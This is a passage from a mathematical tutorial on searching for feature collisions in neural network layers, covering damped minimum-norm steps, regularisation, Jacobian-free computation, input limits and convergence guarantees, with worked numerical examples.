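An alternative to the minimum-norm step is gradient descent on half the squared residual, $\tfrac12\|r\|^2$. Its gradient is $J^\top r$, so a step of size $\tau$ is $d = -\tau J^\top r$. With a single feature, this step differs from the minimum-norm step only in length, but with several features it also differs in direction.

A third option penalises long steps. In *Dual Natural Gradient Descent for Scalable Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Jnini and Vella (2025) take the $d$ that minimises

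$$\tfrac12\|r + Jd\|^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|d\|^2,$$

where $\lambda > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. They train networks to solve differential equations, so their $d$ is a change to the weights, but the algebra is the same for inputs. The solution has two equivalent forms:

$$d = -(J^\top J + \lambda I)^{-1} J^\top r = -J^\top (JJ^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} r.$$

The first form uses an $n$-by-$n$ matrix and the second an $m$-by-$m$ matrix. For the image with 2,048 features, the first matrix has about 22.7 billion entries and the second about 4.2 million. The second form is the minimum-norm formula with $\lambda$ added to the diagonal. This regularised step is called the Levenberg–Marquardt step, and it exists even if $J$ has rank below $m$.

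Singular values show how the three steps differ. Each positive singular value $s_i$ of $J$ belongs to an input direction $q_i$ and a feature direction $p_i$, such that moving a distance $c$ along $q_i$ changes the features by $c s_i$ along $p_i$. Let $r_i$ be the component of the residual along $p_i$. To remove it, the input has to move by $-r_i/s_i$ along $q_i$, so the weaker the direction, the further the input must move. The three steps move it by

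$$-\tau s_i r_i, \qquad -\frac{r_i}{s_i}, \qquad -\frac{s_i}{s_i^2 + \lambda}\, r_i,$$

for gradient descent, minimum norm and regularisation respectively. Gradient descent moves the input least in weak directions, where it needs to move furthest.

For example, suppose two features have singular values 10 and 0.1, and the residual has a component of 1 along each feature direction. The table gives the distance moved in each input direction and the predicted fraction of the residual that remains.

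| Step | Moved, $s = 10$ | Left, $s = 10$ | Moved, $s = 0.1$ | Left, $s = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, $\tau = 0.01$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.9999 |
| Minimum norm | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Regularised, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 5 | 0.5 |

Gradient descent multiplies each residual component by about $1 - \tau s_i^2$ at each step. Increasing $\tau$ shrinks the weak component faster, but above $2/10^2 = 0.02$ the strong component would grow at every step. At $\tau = 0.01$, halving the weak component takes about 6,900 steps.

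Under the linear approximation, the minimum-norm step removes both components at once. But it moves 10 units in the weak direction, which may be far enough that the approximation no longer holds. Polyak and Tremba bound the length of this step by $\|r\|$ divided by the smallest singular value, so a single weak direction can allow a very long step.

With regularisation, the step leaves a fraction $\lambda/(s_i^2 + \lambda)$ of each component of the residual. Regularisation hardly changes the step in directions where $s_i^2$ is much larger than $\lambda$, and nearly eliminates it where $s_i^2$ is much smaller. The factor $s_i/(s_i^2+\lambda)$ is never more than $1/(2\sqrt{\lambda})$, so the whole step is no longer than $\|r\|/(2\sqrt{\lambda})$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the step approaches the minimum-norm step. When $\lambda$ is very large, it is nearly a gradient step with $\tau = 1/\lambda$.

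The start at $(2,1)$ in the tanh example illustrates the compromise. A gradient step with $\tau = 0.2$ only reduces the residual from 1.928 to 1.918. The minimum-norm step overshoots to a residual of $-1.998$, while the regularised step with $\lambda = 0.1$ gives $-0.261$. Another start may need a different $\lambda$. The search can also shorten the minimum-norm step by a factor $\eta$. This keeps the step's direction, whereas $\lambda$ shortens the step mainly in the weak directions.

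### Computing the step without the full Jacobian

The Jacobian for our image and its 2,048 features has about 308 million entries. Storing it in single precision takes 1.2 gigabytes, which is feasible but inconvenient, and larger layers or batches of images need more. However, the formulas use $J$ only to multiply vectors, and automatic differentiation can compute these products without forming the matrix.

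Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to each operation in a program. In forward mode, it computes $Jw$ by following an input change $w$ through the network. For $w = (1,1)$ at the first starting point of the tanh example, the values entering the two tanh functions change at rates 1 and 2. Multiplying these rates by the tanh slopes, 0.420 and 0.856, gives 0.420 and 1.711, which add up to $Jw = 2.131$.

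Reverse mode computes $J^\top y$ by working backwards from the features. Here $y = 1$ at the output, and the sum passes this 1 back to each tanh function. Multiplying by the tanh slopes and then by the factors 1 and 2 gives $(0.420, 1.711)$, which is $J^\top$. Ordinary backpropagation is reverse mode applied to a single number, the loss.

*Gradients without Backpropagation* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2022) reports that a forward-mode product typically takes 1 to 3 times as long as running the network once, and a reverse-mode product 5 to 10 times as long, although both figures vary a lot between programs. Forming all of $J$ requires $n$ forward-mode products, one per column, or $m$ reverse-mode products, one per row. For 2,048 features, computing $J$ row by row takes as long as about 10,000 to 20,000 runs of the network.

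The conjugate gradient method avoids this. It solves $JJ^\top y = r$ by repeatedly improving a guess for $y$, and each iteration needs only one new product with $JJ^\top$. For the regularised system, Jnini and Vella describe computing $J^\top y$ with reverse mode, multiplying the result by $J$ with forward mode, and then adding $\lambda y$. One more reverse-mode product at the end gives the step $d = -J^\top y$.

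Each conjugate gradient iteration takes as much computation as 6 to 13 runs of the network, based on figures from Baydin and colleagues, so 50 iterations take as much as roughly 300 to 660 runs. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) estimates that a similar pair of products, taken with respect to the weights, takes about as much computation as one gradient. A step with 50 conjugate gradient iterations therefore takes about as much computation as 50 steps of gradient descent, and a fair comparison of the two methods has to count the iterations as well as the gradient descent steps.

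The extra work can still be worthwhile. In exact arithmetic, conjugate gradients need at most as many iterations as $JJ^\top$ has distinct eigenvalues, which are the squares of the singular values of $J$. For the example in the table, two iterations would remove the predicted residual, compared with thousands of gradient steps. For a real network, $J$ may have thousands of distinct singular values. The number of iterations then depends on how widely they are spread, and rounding errors increase it.

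Fadel and colleagues found that conjugate gradients often gave inaccurate projections when the system was ill-conditioned, that is, when its largest and smallest eigenvalues differed greatly. They fixed this by repeatedly making the method's search directions perpendicular again. Jnini and Vella instead use a preconditioner, an approximate inverse that brings the eigenvalues closer together. Regularisation also helps. In the table's example, setting $\lambda = 1$ reduces the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest from 10,000 to 100.

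For a moderate number of features, Jnini and Vella prefer to build $JJ^\top$ in blocks and solve the system directly. This uses every row of $J$ but doesn't require storing them all at once. With 2,048 features, $JJ^\top$ takes about 17 megabytes, so a direct solution is practical if conjugate gradients converge slowly. *Simple Approximate Varieties* recommends another direct method, the QR decomposition of $J$, which it describes as more efficient than computing the pseudoinverse.

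Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, avoid the linear system altogether by solving an easier problem. They start near $x_0$ and move away from it while trying to keep the features nearly constant. Steps in the null space of $J$ would do this, but they considered computing $J$ and its singular value decomposition too slow for large feature spaces. Instead, they compute the gradient $g$ of $\|f(x) - f(x_0)\|$ and remove its direction from a random vector $w$:

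$$w - \frac{w \cdot g}{g \cdot g}\, g.$$

Each step needs only one gradient. To first order, the step preserves the length of the residual, although individual features can still change. It can therefore maintain a near-collision, but it doesn't reduce the difference between two inputs' features.

### Keeping the inputs within range

A step can push pixel values below 0 or above 1, and the result is then no longer a valid image. The permitted inputs form a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each number. The simplest remedy is to take the step and then clip, which means moving every value that is out of range to the nearest limit. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) notes that the main techniques for generating adversarial examples did this at the time, and proposes including the limits in the linearised problem instead. For a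 collision search, the problem becomes

$$\min_d \|d\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad Jd = -r \ \text{ and } \ \ell_i \le x_i + d_i \le h_i \ \text{ for every input } i,$$

where $\ell_i$ and $h_i$ are the limits. The solution projects $x$ onto the intersection of the affine subspace and the box.

With one feature, the step is easy to compute. We move $x$ along the gradient, hold each input at its limit once it gets there, and let the others continue until the predicted residual is zero. Sorting the inputs by when they reach their limits makes this fast. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) uses such a projection to find adversarial examples. The projection takes much less compute than running the network, except for shallow models.

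Suppose that both inputs in the tanh example have to stay between $-0.3$ and 1. From $(1, 0.2)$, the minimum-norm step would lower $v$ to $-0.429$. Clipping the result gives $(0.846, -0.3)$, where the linear approximation predicts a residual of 0.221. The exact projection also stops at $v = -0.3$ but lowers $u$ further, to 0.319, so the predicted residual is zero. Solving the linearised problem exactly can still give a worse step through the real network. Here the true residual is $-0.228$ after the exact projection, compared with 0.152 after clipping, because the slope of $\tanh u$ more than doubles over the longer step.

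With many features, there is no such simple sorting method. We can instead keep $J$ fixed and alternate between projecting onto the affine subspace and clipping to the box. This converges to a point in both sets if they intersect, but usually not to the one nearest $x$. To find the nearest point, *Pinet* (2025) uses the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, which also alternates between two simple sets but carries a correction from one round to the next. *Pinet* applies it to a network's outputs, but the geometry is the same for a step in input space. Because $J$ stays fixed, a direct solver can factorise $JJ^\top$ once and reuse the result in each round.

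The affine subspace and the box may not intersect. Croce and Hein then move to the corner of the box closest to the hyperplane, leaving any input with zero derivative unchanged. This makes sense for adversarial examples but can make a collision search fail. If the limits in the tanh example are 0 and 1, the lowest residual that the linear approximation predicts in the box is 0.379, at the corner $(0,0)$, which is $x_0$ itself. The true residual there is zero only because the two inputs are now the same. Since $f$ increases with both $u$ and $v$, no other point in the box collides with $x_0$.

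## How do damping and repetition turn the step into a search?

The first step in the tanh example removed more than 99% of the residual because it started where both curves were fairly close to straight. A single step rarely removes that much in a deep network, so we take only part of the step, recompute the Jacobian at the new point and repeat.

### The complete algorithm

1. Choose the layer, the reference input $x_0$, the tolerance $\delta$ and a minimum input distance $D$. The layer determines $f$ and the number of equations to solve. It's important to fix $\delta$ and $D$ in advance, because almost any result would pass if we chose them afterwards.
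2. Choose a start $x$ much further than $D$ from $x_0$, such as another photograph or random noise. The reference input itself has zero residual, so a search that starts close to it may simply return to it.
3. Compute the residual $r = f(x) - f(x_0)$ and the minimum-norm step $d = -J^\top(JJ^\top)^{-1}r$. As explained above, the shortest solution is usually the safest.
4. Damp the step. Start with $\eta = 1$ and halve it until
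$$\|f(x+\eta d) - f(x_0)\| \le \left(1 - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\right)\|r\|.$$
The linear approximation predicts that the residual shrinks by a fraction $\eta$, and this test requires at least half of that decrease. If the inputs have limits, clip $x + \eta d$ before testing it.
5. Move to the new point and stop if $\|r\| \le \delta$ and $\|x - x_0\| \ge D$. The residual has to come from the network itself, because the linear approximation can predict zero where the true residual is large.
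6. Otherwise, go back to step 3. If $x$ has come closer to $x_0$ than $D$, $\eta$ has become tiny or the search has reached a set number of steps, go back to step 2 instead. Many failures depend on the start, so a new one is often a better use of computing time than more steps.

Steps 3 and 4 come from numerical analysis. Polyak and Tremba developed damped minimum-norm steps for equations with more unknowns than conditions, and Pes and Rodriguez used them to fit physical models to data. Neither method requires solutions to be a minimum distance from a known one, because that condition matters only in collision search. Polyak and Tremba's test problem has the form of a one-layer network with 60 inputs, 21 units and an increasing activation function. In the studies of trained networks, Li and colleagues searched with gradient descent, while Atzmon and colleagues repeated the minimum-norm step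 on networks with one or two outputs.

### A full step that overshoots

We can see why damping is necessary by moving the start in the tanh example. Let $f(u,v) = \tanh u + \tanh 2v$ and $x_0 = (0,0)$ as before, but start at $(3, 1.5)$. Both tanh functions are then 0.995, so the residual is 1.990, close to the maximum of 2. Both curves are almost flat, which makes the Jacobian very small:

$$J = (0.0099,\; 0.0197), \qquad d = (-40.3,\; -80.7).$$

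The full step ends at $(-37.3, -79.2)$, where the residual is $-2.000$, which has the opposite sign from before and is slightly larger in magnitude. Both units are saturated, with inputs so far from zero that the activation function is flat. In double precision, both tanh values round to $-1$ and the computed derivatives are exactly zero, so the next step would divide by zero.

Pes and Rodriguez call the damping parameter "indispensable" for convergence. *Sparse solutions of optimal control via Newton method for under-determined systems* (2019) explains that the undamped method converges only from a good enough starting point, and that adjusting the step size may remove this restriction.

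### Backtracking

The halving in step 4 is called backtracking. From $(3, 1.5)$, it tries five values of $\eta$:

| $\eta$ | End of the step | Size of residual | Largest size allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(-37.3, -79.2)$ | 2.000 | 0.995 |
| 1/2 | $(-17.2, -38.8)$ | 2.000 | 1.493 |
| 1/4 | $(-7.1, -18.7)$ | 2.000 | 1.741 |
| 1/8 | $(-2.0, -8.6)$ | 1.967 | 1.866 |
| 1/16 | $(0.48, -3.54)$ | 0.555 | 1.928 |

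The search accepts $\eta = 1/16$, with a residual of $-0.555$. If any decrease were enough, it would have accepted $\eta = 1/8$, which barely improves the residual and leaves the second unit more saturated than before. Pes and Rodriguez also halve the step. Their test, which uses the squared residual, is slightly weaker but also accepts $\eta = 1/16$ here.

At the new point, the derivative is 0.802 with respect to $u$ but only 0.000006 with respect to $v$, so from here on the search moves almost entirely in $u$. The next four full steps all pass the test, taking $u$ to 1.17, 1.72, 2.23 and 2.74, and the residual to $-0.176$, $-0.062$, $-0.023$ and $-0.008$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the search stops there, at a distance of 4.48 from $x_0$, compared with 3.35 at the start.

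This is a valid near-collision, but the search has drifted into saturation again. For large $u$, $\tanh u$ falls short of 1 by about $2e^{-2u}$ and has a slope of about $4e^{-2u}$. Each step is the ratio of the two, about 0.5, and reduces the residual by a factor of about 2.7. Where the derivatives stay well away from zero, the method eventually converges much faster, because each new residual is roughly proportional to the square of the last. The result also isn't very specific, since any point with $u \ge 3$ and $v \le -1.5$ has a residual smaller than 0.005 because both curves are flat there.

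Backtracking accepts the first step length that passes, which may not be the best. One more halving, to $\eta = 1/32$, would have given a residual of $-0.027$ at $(1.74, -1.02)$, where neither unit is as saturated. Polyak and Tremba mention choosing $\eta$ to minimise the residual along the step instead. Each extra value of $\eta$ requires one more run of the network but no new Jacobian.

To see why halving eventually works, we need to know how wrong the linear approximation can be. Suppose that the Jacobian changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved, where $L$ is its Lipschitz constant. For a step $d$ of length $h$,

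$$f(x+d) - f(x) - Jd = \int_0^1 \big(J(x+\theta d) - J(x)\big)\,d\;\mathrm{d}\theta.$$

The matrix in the brackets stretches $d$ by a factor of at most $L\theta h$, so the right-hand side has length at most

$$\int_0^1 L\theta h \cdot h\;\mathrm{d}\theta = \tfrac12 L h^2.$$

Applying this to the damped step gives the bound in Polyak and Tremba's analysis:

$$\|f(x+\eta d) - f(x_0)\| \le (1-\eta)\|r\| + \tfrac12 L\eta^2\|d\|^2.$$

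If $J$ has rank $m$, a short enough step always reduces the residual, because the first term falls in proportion to $\eta$ while the error grows only with $\eta^2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\eta = \|r\|/(L\|d\|^2)$, or at $\eta = 1$ if that value is above 1. Any $\eta$ up to this minimizer also passes the test in step 4, so the halving must end.

Using this formula directly can make the steps much smaller than necessary, because $L$ is a worst case over the whole region. In the tanh example, $L$ is about 3.08 because the curve of $\tanh 2v$ bends most sharply near the middle. From $(3, 1.5)$, the formula gives $\eta \approx 0.00008$, nearly 800 times smaller than the value backtracking accepted. $L$ is also hard to compute for a deep network. Polyak and Tremba's adaptive method instead starts with a guess for the step size and reduces it whenever the residual doesn't fall enough.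 It keeps the reduced guess for later steps, which avoids some failed attempts, and a variant lets the guess grow again.

### Trust regions and regularisation

A trust region limits the length of the step before the search tries it. We choose a radius $R$ within which we expect the linear approximation to be useful and minimise $\|r + Jd\|$ subject to $\|d\| \le R$. We then compare the actual decrease in the residual with the predicted one. If the actual decrease is much smaller, we reject the step and reduce $R$. If it is close to the prediction or larger, we accept the step and may increase $R$ for the next one.

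With $R = 1$, the first step from $(3, 1.5)$ ends at $(2.55, 0.61)$. The predicted decrease is 0.022, but the residual falls by 0.165, to 1.825, so we can double $R$ to 2. The next step ends at $(2.47, -1.39)$, where the residual is $-0.007$, within the tolerance. The numbers depend on our choice of $R$, but the example shows the advantage of recomputing the Jacobian after a short step. At $(2.55, 0.61)$, $\tanh 2v$ is much steeper than at the start, so the second step changes mainly $v$.

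Levenberg–Marquardt regularisation, the penalty on long steps introduced above, also shortens the step before we take it. During a search, we usually increase $\lambda$ after a failed step and decrease it after a successful one. From $(3, 1.5)$, $\lambda = 0.1$ only reduces the residual to 1.969, $\lambda = 0.001$ overshoots to $-2.000$, and $\lambda = 0.01$ brings it to $-0.190$.

If the minimum-norm step is longer than $R$, the trust-region step is the regularised step with $\lambda$ chosen to make its length $R$. With only one feature, all three methods move in the same direction and differ only in how far they go.

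With several features, backtracking and regularisation can produce steps in different directions. In the earlier example with singular values 10 and 0.1, the minimum-norm step moved 10 units in the weak direction. If that is too far and backtracking reduces $\eta$ to 0.1, both components of the predicted residual fall by only 10%, whereas the regularised step with $\lambda = 0.01$ removed nearly all of the strong component and half of the weak one.

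Backtracking is a good first choice if the singular values are all of similar size, because it computes the step once and then only has to run the network. Regularisation is better if some singular values are very small, though each new $\lambda$ generally requires solving the linear system again. If the curvature varies a lot between regions, a trust region helps because it carries its radius over from one step to the next. These methods can be combined, for instance by backtracking along a regularised step.

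Polyak and Tremba compare their method with a variant by Nesterov that minimises $\|r + Jd\| + M\|d\|^2$ and adjusts $M$ at each iteration. Unlike the Levenberg–Marquardt formula, this variant doesn't square the residual term. Polyak and Tremba object that it isn't clear how to solve this minimisation problem, whereas the minimum-norm step has an explicit formula.

### Walking along the level set

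We can also search in the opposite way. Instead of starting far from $x_0$ and closing the gap in features, we start at $x_0$, where the residual is already zero, and try to increase the distance. Each move has two parts:

1. Take a step $t$ of length $h$ in the null space of $J$ at the current point.
2. Correct the result with minimum-norm steps until $\|f(x) - f(x_0)\| \le \delta$. If this takes too many steps, return to the previous point and try again with a smaller $h$.

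The walk ends when the distance from $x_0$ reaches $D$.

Since $Jt = 0$, the linear approximation predicts no change in the features, so any actual change is approximation error. By the bound above, this error is at most $\tfrac12 Lh^2$. For $f(u,v) = u^2 + v^2$, $L$ is 2 and the bound is $h^2$, which is exactly how much a tangent step changed the feature in the circle example.

Smith and colleagues use the same idea to explain how to find collisions without correction. After $N$ steps of length $h$, the errors add up to at most $\tfrac12 NLh^2$. This bound equals $\tfrac12 LCh$, where $C = Nh$ is the total path length, so halving the step length while keeping $C$ fixed halves the bound. On the circle, moving a total length of 5 in one step takes the feature from 25 to 50. With 50 steps it ends at 25.5, and with 500 steps at 25.05.

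Correction is usually more efficient than making the steps ever shorter. A tangent step of length 0.1 from $(3,4)$ leads to $(3.08, 3.94)$, where the feature is 25.01. A single minimum-norm step of length 0.001 then reduces it to 25.000001. In general, if the singular values are at least $\sigma$, the first correction is no longer than $Lh^2/(2\sigma)$, so for small $h$ it undoes very little of the move. Each correction has to compare the features with those of $x_0$, because small errors could still accumulate if it used those of the previous point.

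This combination comes from methods for random sampling on curved surfaces. *Monte Carlo on manifolds* (Zappa, Holmes-Cerfon and Goodman, 2017) applied it to problems such as spheres that stick together at fixed distances. Its method moves at random in the tangent space, which is the null space of the Jacobian, and then returns to the surface. The correction moves only along the gradients computed at the original point, because this simplifies the calculation of sampling probabilities. Such a correction may not exist if the tangent step is too long, and on our circle of radius 5, it can't exist for a step longer than 5. A collision search doesn't need correct sampling probabilities, so it can recompute the gradients at each correction.

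The correction can still fail. *Hybrid Monte Carlo methods for sampling probability measures on submanifolds* (2018) counts it as failed if it hasn't met its stopping criteria after a set number of iterations, and notes that long moves usually start it far from the surface. Zappa and colleagues found that corrections took most of their computing time, and that a low iteration limit made the method significantly more efficient. For inputs with many dimensions, *Monte Carlo on manifolds in high dimensions* (2023) gets the tangent step by solving a linear system, without inverting a matrix. It also compares the current error with an earlier one during the correction, which can reveal a failing correction before it reaches the limit.

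The choice of null-space direction determines how far the walk gets. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing steps with non-negative inner products so that they don't cancel. They estimate that the distance from $x_0$ then grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the condition also allows perpendicular steps, and $N$ of these with length $h$ reach a distance of only $h\sqrt{N}$. For 10,000 steps of length 0.01, that distance is 1, compared with 100 if every step points the same way. Independent random directions are nearly perpendicular in an image with many thousands of pixels, so a walk that picks a new one at every step moves away from $x_0$ slowly. Projecting the same direction into the null space at each step usually works better.

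The search can also aim for a second image. At each step, Balasubramanian and colleagues take the difference between a target image and the current one and remove the part parallel to the gradient. They warn that a large step works well where the curvature is low but can noticeably reduce the network's confidence where the curvature is high, so they add a small change that raises the confidence, limited to a fixed amount per pixel. Their walk only has to preserve the network's confidence in one class, whereas the correction for a feature collision must restore all $m$ features.

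In the simplified walk described earlier, Smith and colleagues use only the gradient of $\|f(x) - f(x_0)\|$. This gradient gives no usable direction at $x_0$, so they have to make a small random change to the input before the first step. The walk also has no correction, so they have to balance the distance covered against the error in the features and the number of steps.

For the tanh example, walking is much easier than starting far away. The null space at $(0,0)$ contains $(2,-1)$, and every point along this direction is an exact collision because $\tanh 2t$ and $\tanh(-2t)$ sum to zero. The level set here is a straight line, so the walk needs no correction. Most level sets are curved, and some consist of separate pieces. A walk with short steps stays on the piece that contains $x_0$, even if another piece has inputs that look more different from $x_0$. Zappa and colleagues note that it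 is hard to tell computationally whether a walk has stayed on one piece or jumped between several. A search that starts far from $x_0$ can reach other pieces directly.

### How the search fails

A low residual alone doesn't show that the search has worked. The following signs help to identify what has gone wrong.

| Failure | Sign | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Falling back to $x_0$ | The residual and the distance from $x_0$ shrink together | A more distant start, or an added null-space move away from $x_0$ |
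| Stalled residual | $\|r\|$ levels off above $\delta$ | Regularisation or a new start |
| Saturation | Derivatives almost vanish and full steps become very long | A trust region, or a start with less extreme activations |
| Rank-deficient Jacobian | The smallest singular value is zero or close to it | Regularisation, or leaving out the smallest singular values |
| Inputs out of range | Clipping undoes most of the decrease in the residual | A step that takes the limits into account, or a new start |

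A search that is falling back to $x_0$ is easy to miss because the residual shrinks steadily. Suppose the reference input for $f(u,v) = u^2 + v^2$ is the origin, which has no collision partner. From $(3,4)$, the minimum-norm step goes to $(1.5, 2)$, and each further step also halves the distance from the origin and divides the residual by four. Every full step passes the backtracking test, so only by checking the distance can one tell that the search is approaching the reference input.

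If the level set does have distant points, adding a null-space move away from $x_0$ can help, but that move needs damping too. Pes and Rodriguez studied the reverse problem, in which a null-space move brings the solution closer to a chosen point. An earlier method damped only the minimum-norm part of the step, and the undamped null-space move sometimes increased the residual. For a circle of radius 1.43, this method took 350 iterations on average, and for a radius of 1.33 it didn't converge within 500. Pes and Rodriguez fixed this by giving the null-space move its own damping factor.

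A residual can stall even if every step passes the backtracking test. *Greedy Gauss-Newton algorithm for finding sparse solutions to nonlinear underdetermined systems* (2016) cites a classical theorem about methods that use such a test. If the inputs with a residual no larger than the initial one form a closed and bounded set, the slope of $\tfrac12\|r\|^2$ along the search direction tends to zero. This doesn't mean that the residual does. For the minimum-norm step, the size of the slope is

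$$\frac{\|r\|^2}{\|d\|} \ge \sigma\|r\|,$$

where $\sigma$ is a lower bound on the singular values. If a positive $\sigma$ holds throughout the search, the residual has to vanish along with the slope. Under the theorem's conditions, a stall is therefore possible only if the smallest singular value gets arbitrarily close to zero. In the tanh example, the set of inputs isn't bounded, so the theorem doesn't apply and the search can also drift further and further into saturation.

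Even a Jacobian that is close to having rank below $m$ amplifies rounding errors. Pes and Rodriguez found that the rank often drops near a solution. They estimate it from the largest gap between consecutive singular values, where the value above the gap must be at least 100 times the next and larger than $10^{-8}$. They then ignore every value below the gap. This works well if there is a clear gap, but they warn that the rank is hard to estimate if the singular values decrease gradually. Regularisation is then safer because it doesn't need a cutoff. Ignoring a singular value also means the step no longer reduces that component of the residual.

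Limits on the inputs can make a collision unusable even when its features match. Bogdanov and colleagues added a fixed pattern to clothing images, which could push black and white pixels out of the permitted range of 0 to 255, so they first shifted all pixel values towards grey. This lowered the accuracy of a classifier using the images' features from about 89% to 86.5%. The same adjustment can help a collision search, but it also changes the reference input, so the result is a collision with the greyer image, not the original.

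## When is the search guaranteed to reach a near-collision?

A damped search can stall, drift into saturation or fall back to $x_0$. We can rule out all three failures in advance if the Jacobian is well behaved in a large enough region around the starting point and the starting point is far enough from $x_0$. The proof also bounds how many steps the search takes and how far it moves.

As before, $\sigma > 0$ is a lower bound on the Jacobian's $m$ singular values in that region, and $L$ is its Lipschitz constant there.

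### How many steps the search takes

Let $\rho = \|r\|$ be the size of the residual. As shown above, a damped step leaves a residual of at most $(1-\eta)\rho + \tfrac12 L\eta^2\|d\|^2$. The minimum-norm step $d$ is no longer than $\rho/\sigma$, so

$$\rho_{\text{next}} \le (1-\eta)\rho + \frac{L\eta^2\rho^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\eta = \sigma^2/(L\rho)$. We use this value if it is below 1, and $\eta = 1$ otherwise. As long as $\rho$ is larger than $\sigma^2/L$, the steps are damped, and substituting $\eta$ gives

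$$\rho_{\text{next}} \le \rho - \frac{\sigma^2}{2L}.$$

Each damped step therefore lowers the residual by at least the same fixed amount. Once $\rho$ is at most $\sigma^2/L$, the search takes full steps, and

$$\rho_{\text{next}} \le \frac{L\rho^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The first full step at least halves the residual, and later ones shrink it much faster.

Polyak and Tremba analyse this rule for choosing $\eta$. If the initial residual is $\rho_0$, the search takes at most $2L\rho_0/\sigma^2 - 2$ damped steps, rounded up. After $k$ full steps, the residual is at most $(2\sigma^2/L)\,2^{-2^k}$. For example, if $\sigma = 1$, $L = 10$ and $\rho_0 = 5$, at most 98 damped steps bring the residual down to 0.1, and five full steps then bring it below $10^{-6}$.

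With full steps alone, the same inequality guarantees convergence only if $\rho_0$ is below $2\sigma^2/L$, which is 0.2 in this example. Damping removes this restriction, so the damped search converges from any starting point if the bounds $\sigma$ and $L$ hold in the whole input space.

We rarely know $\sigma$ and $L$, but backtracking gives nearly the same guarantee without them. The halving stops no later than when $\eta$ first falls to $\sigma^2/(L\rho)$ or below, so the accepted $\eta$ is at least half the ideal value. Each damped step then lowers the residual by at least $\sigma^2/(4L)$. In the worst case, this doubles the number of damped steps, but the search often needs far fewer.

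### How far the search moves

To show that the search doesn't end at $x_0$, we need to limit its total movement. Whether we choose $\eta$ by the formula or by backtracking, each step lowers the residual by at least $\eta\rho/2$ and moves the input by at most $\eta\rho/\sigma$. Moving a total distance $s$ therefore lowers the residual by at least $\sigma s/2$. Since the residual can't fall below zero, the total movement is at most

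$$\frac{2\rho_0}{\sigma}.$$

If the start is further than this from $x_0$, the search can't end at $x_0$. If the search starts at least $D + 2\rho_0/\sigma$ away from $x_0$, it ends at least $D$ away.

The same formula gives the region where the bounds must hold, which is the ball of radius $2\rho_0/\sigma$ around the start. When the residual has fallen to $\rho$, the search has moved at most $2(\rho_0 - \rho)/\sigma$. Even a full step from there adds at most $\rho/\sigma$, so every point the search tries is inside the ball.

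The proof doesn't cover clipping. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, the proof applies directly only if the whole ball fits inside the box of permitted images, so the ball's radius can be at most 0.5. The starting image must then have a residual of at most $\sigma/4$, which is a severe restriction for a search that starts from an unrelated photograph.

Shorter steps give a better distance bound, but the search takes many more of them. Polyak and Tremba use very short steps to prove that an exact solution exists within $\rho_0/\sigma$ of the start if the bounds hold in a slightly larger ball. Curvature has almost no effect on a very short step, so moving a distance $s$ lowers the residual by almost $\sigma s$ instead of $\sigma s/2$.

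### Testing the distance bound on a random matrix

We can see how cautious the distance bound is by applying it to a linear function $f(x) = Wx$, where $W$ is an $m$-by-$n$ matrix of independent standard normal numbers. Suppose that the start is at distance 1 from $x_0$ in a random direction. The residual is then about $\sqrt m$. For large matrices, the smallest singular value is about $\sqrt n - \sqrt m$, an estimate that Montanari and Subag (2023), in *Solving systems of Random Equations via First and Second-Order Optimization Algorithms*, also use. The movement bound is therefore

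$$\frac{2\sqrt m}{\sqrt n - \sqrt m}.$$

It is below 1, the starting distance, only if $\sqrt n > 3\sqrt m$, which means $n > 9m$.

Li and colleagues tested a digit classifier whose first layer has 784 inputs and 256 units, a compression ratio of only about 3. For a random matrix of that size, $\sqrt n = 28$, $\sqrt m = 16$ and $\sigma \approx 12$. The bound gives no guarantee at this size, but an exact projection keeps about 82% of the starting distance.

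| Estimate | Movement | Distance from $x_0$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Damped-step bound, $2\rho_0/\sigma$ | at most 2.67 | no guarantee |
| Full-step bound, $\rho_0/\sigma$ | at most 1.33 | no guarantee |
| Actual step length with the triangle inequality | 0.57 | at least 0.43 |
| Exact projection | 0.57 | 0.82 |

Part of the gap comes from damping. A linear function has $L = 0$, so one full step solves the equation, and dropping the unnecessary factor of 2 would change the condition to $n > 4m$. Another part comes from dividing the whole residual by $\sigma$, as if it all lay along the weakest direction, although a random start spreads it over all $m$ directions.

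The rest of the gap comes from the triangle inequality, which allows for a step that points straight at $x_0$. The step is actually perpendicular to the part of $x - x_0$ in the null space, so by Pythagoras' theorem the remaining distance is $\sqrt{1 - 0.57^2} \approx 0.82$. In general it is $\sqrt{1 - m/n}$, so at $n = 9m$, where the bound starts to guarantee a separate solution, the projection keeps 94% of the distance.

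However, an unlucky start can do as badly as the full-step bound allows. If $x - x_0$ points along the weakest singular direction, then $\rho_0/\sigma$ is exactly the starting distance and the step returns to $x_0$. The 82% applies to random directions, so a search still has to measure the final distance.

### Certifying an exact collision

We can recognise a near-collision without a theorem by computing the residual and the distance from $x_0$. We may also want to know whether an exact collision lies nearby, since exact collisions persist through all later layers. The same inequalities, applied at the final point of a search, can show that one does.

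Let $\rho$ be the residual at the final point $x$, and let $\sigma_x$ be the smallest singular value of the Jacobian at that point alone. Moving a distance $h$ lowers the smallest singular value by at most $Lh$, so it is still at least $\sigma_x/2$ anywhere within $\sigma_x/(2L)$ of $x$. Applying the existence result for short steps to this ball shows that if

$$\frac{L\rho}{\sigma_x^2} < \frac14,$$

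then $f(x') = f(x_0)$ for some $x'$ within $2\rho/\sigma_x$ of $x$. Polyak and Tremba prove this version of the Newton–Kantorovich theorem, a classical result that uses the derivative at one point and a bound on its rate of change nearby. If $x$ is further than $2\rho/\sigma_x$ from $x_0$, then $x'$ can't be $x_0$, and the two form an exact collision.

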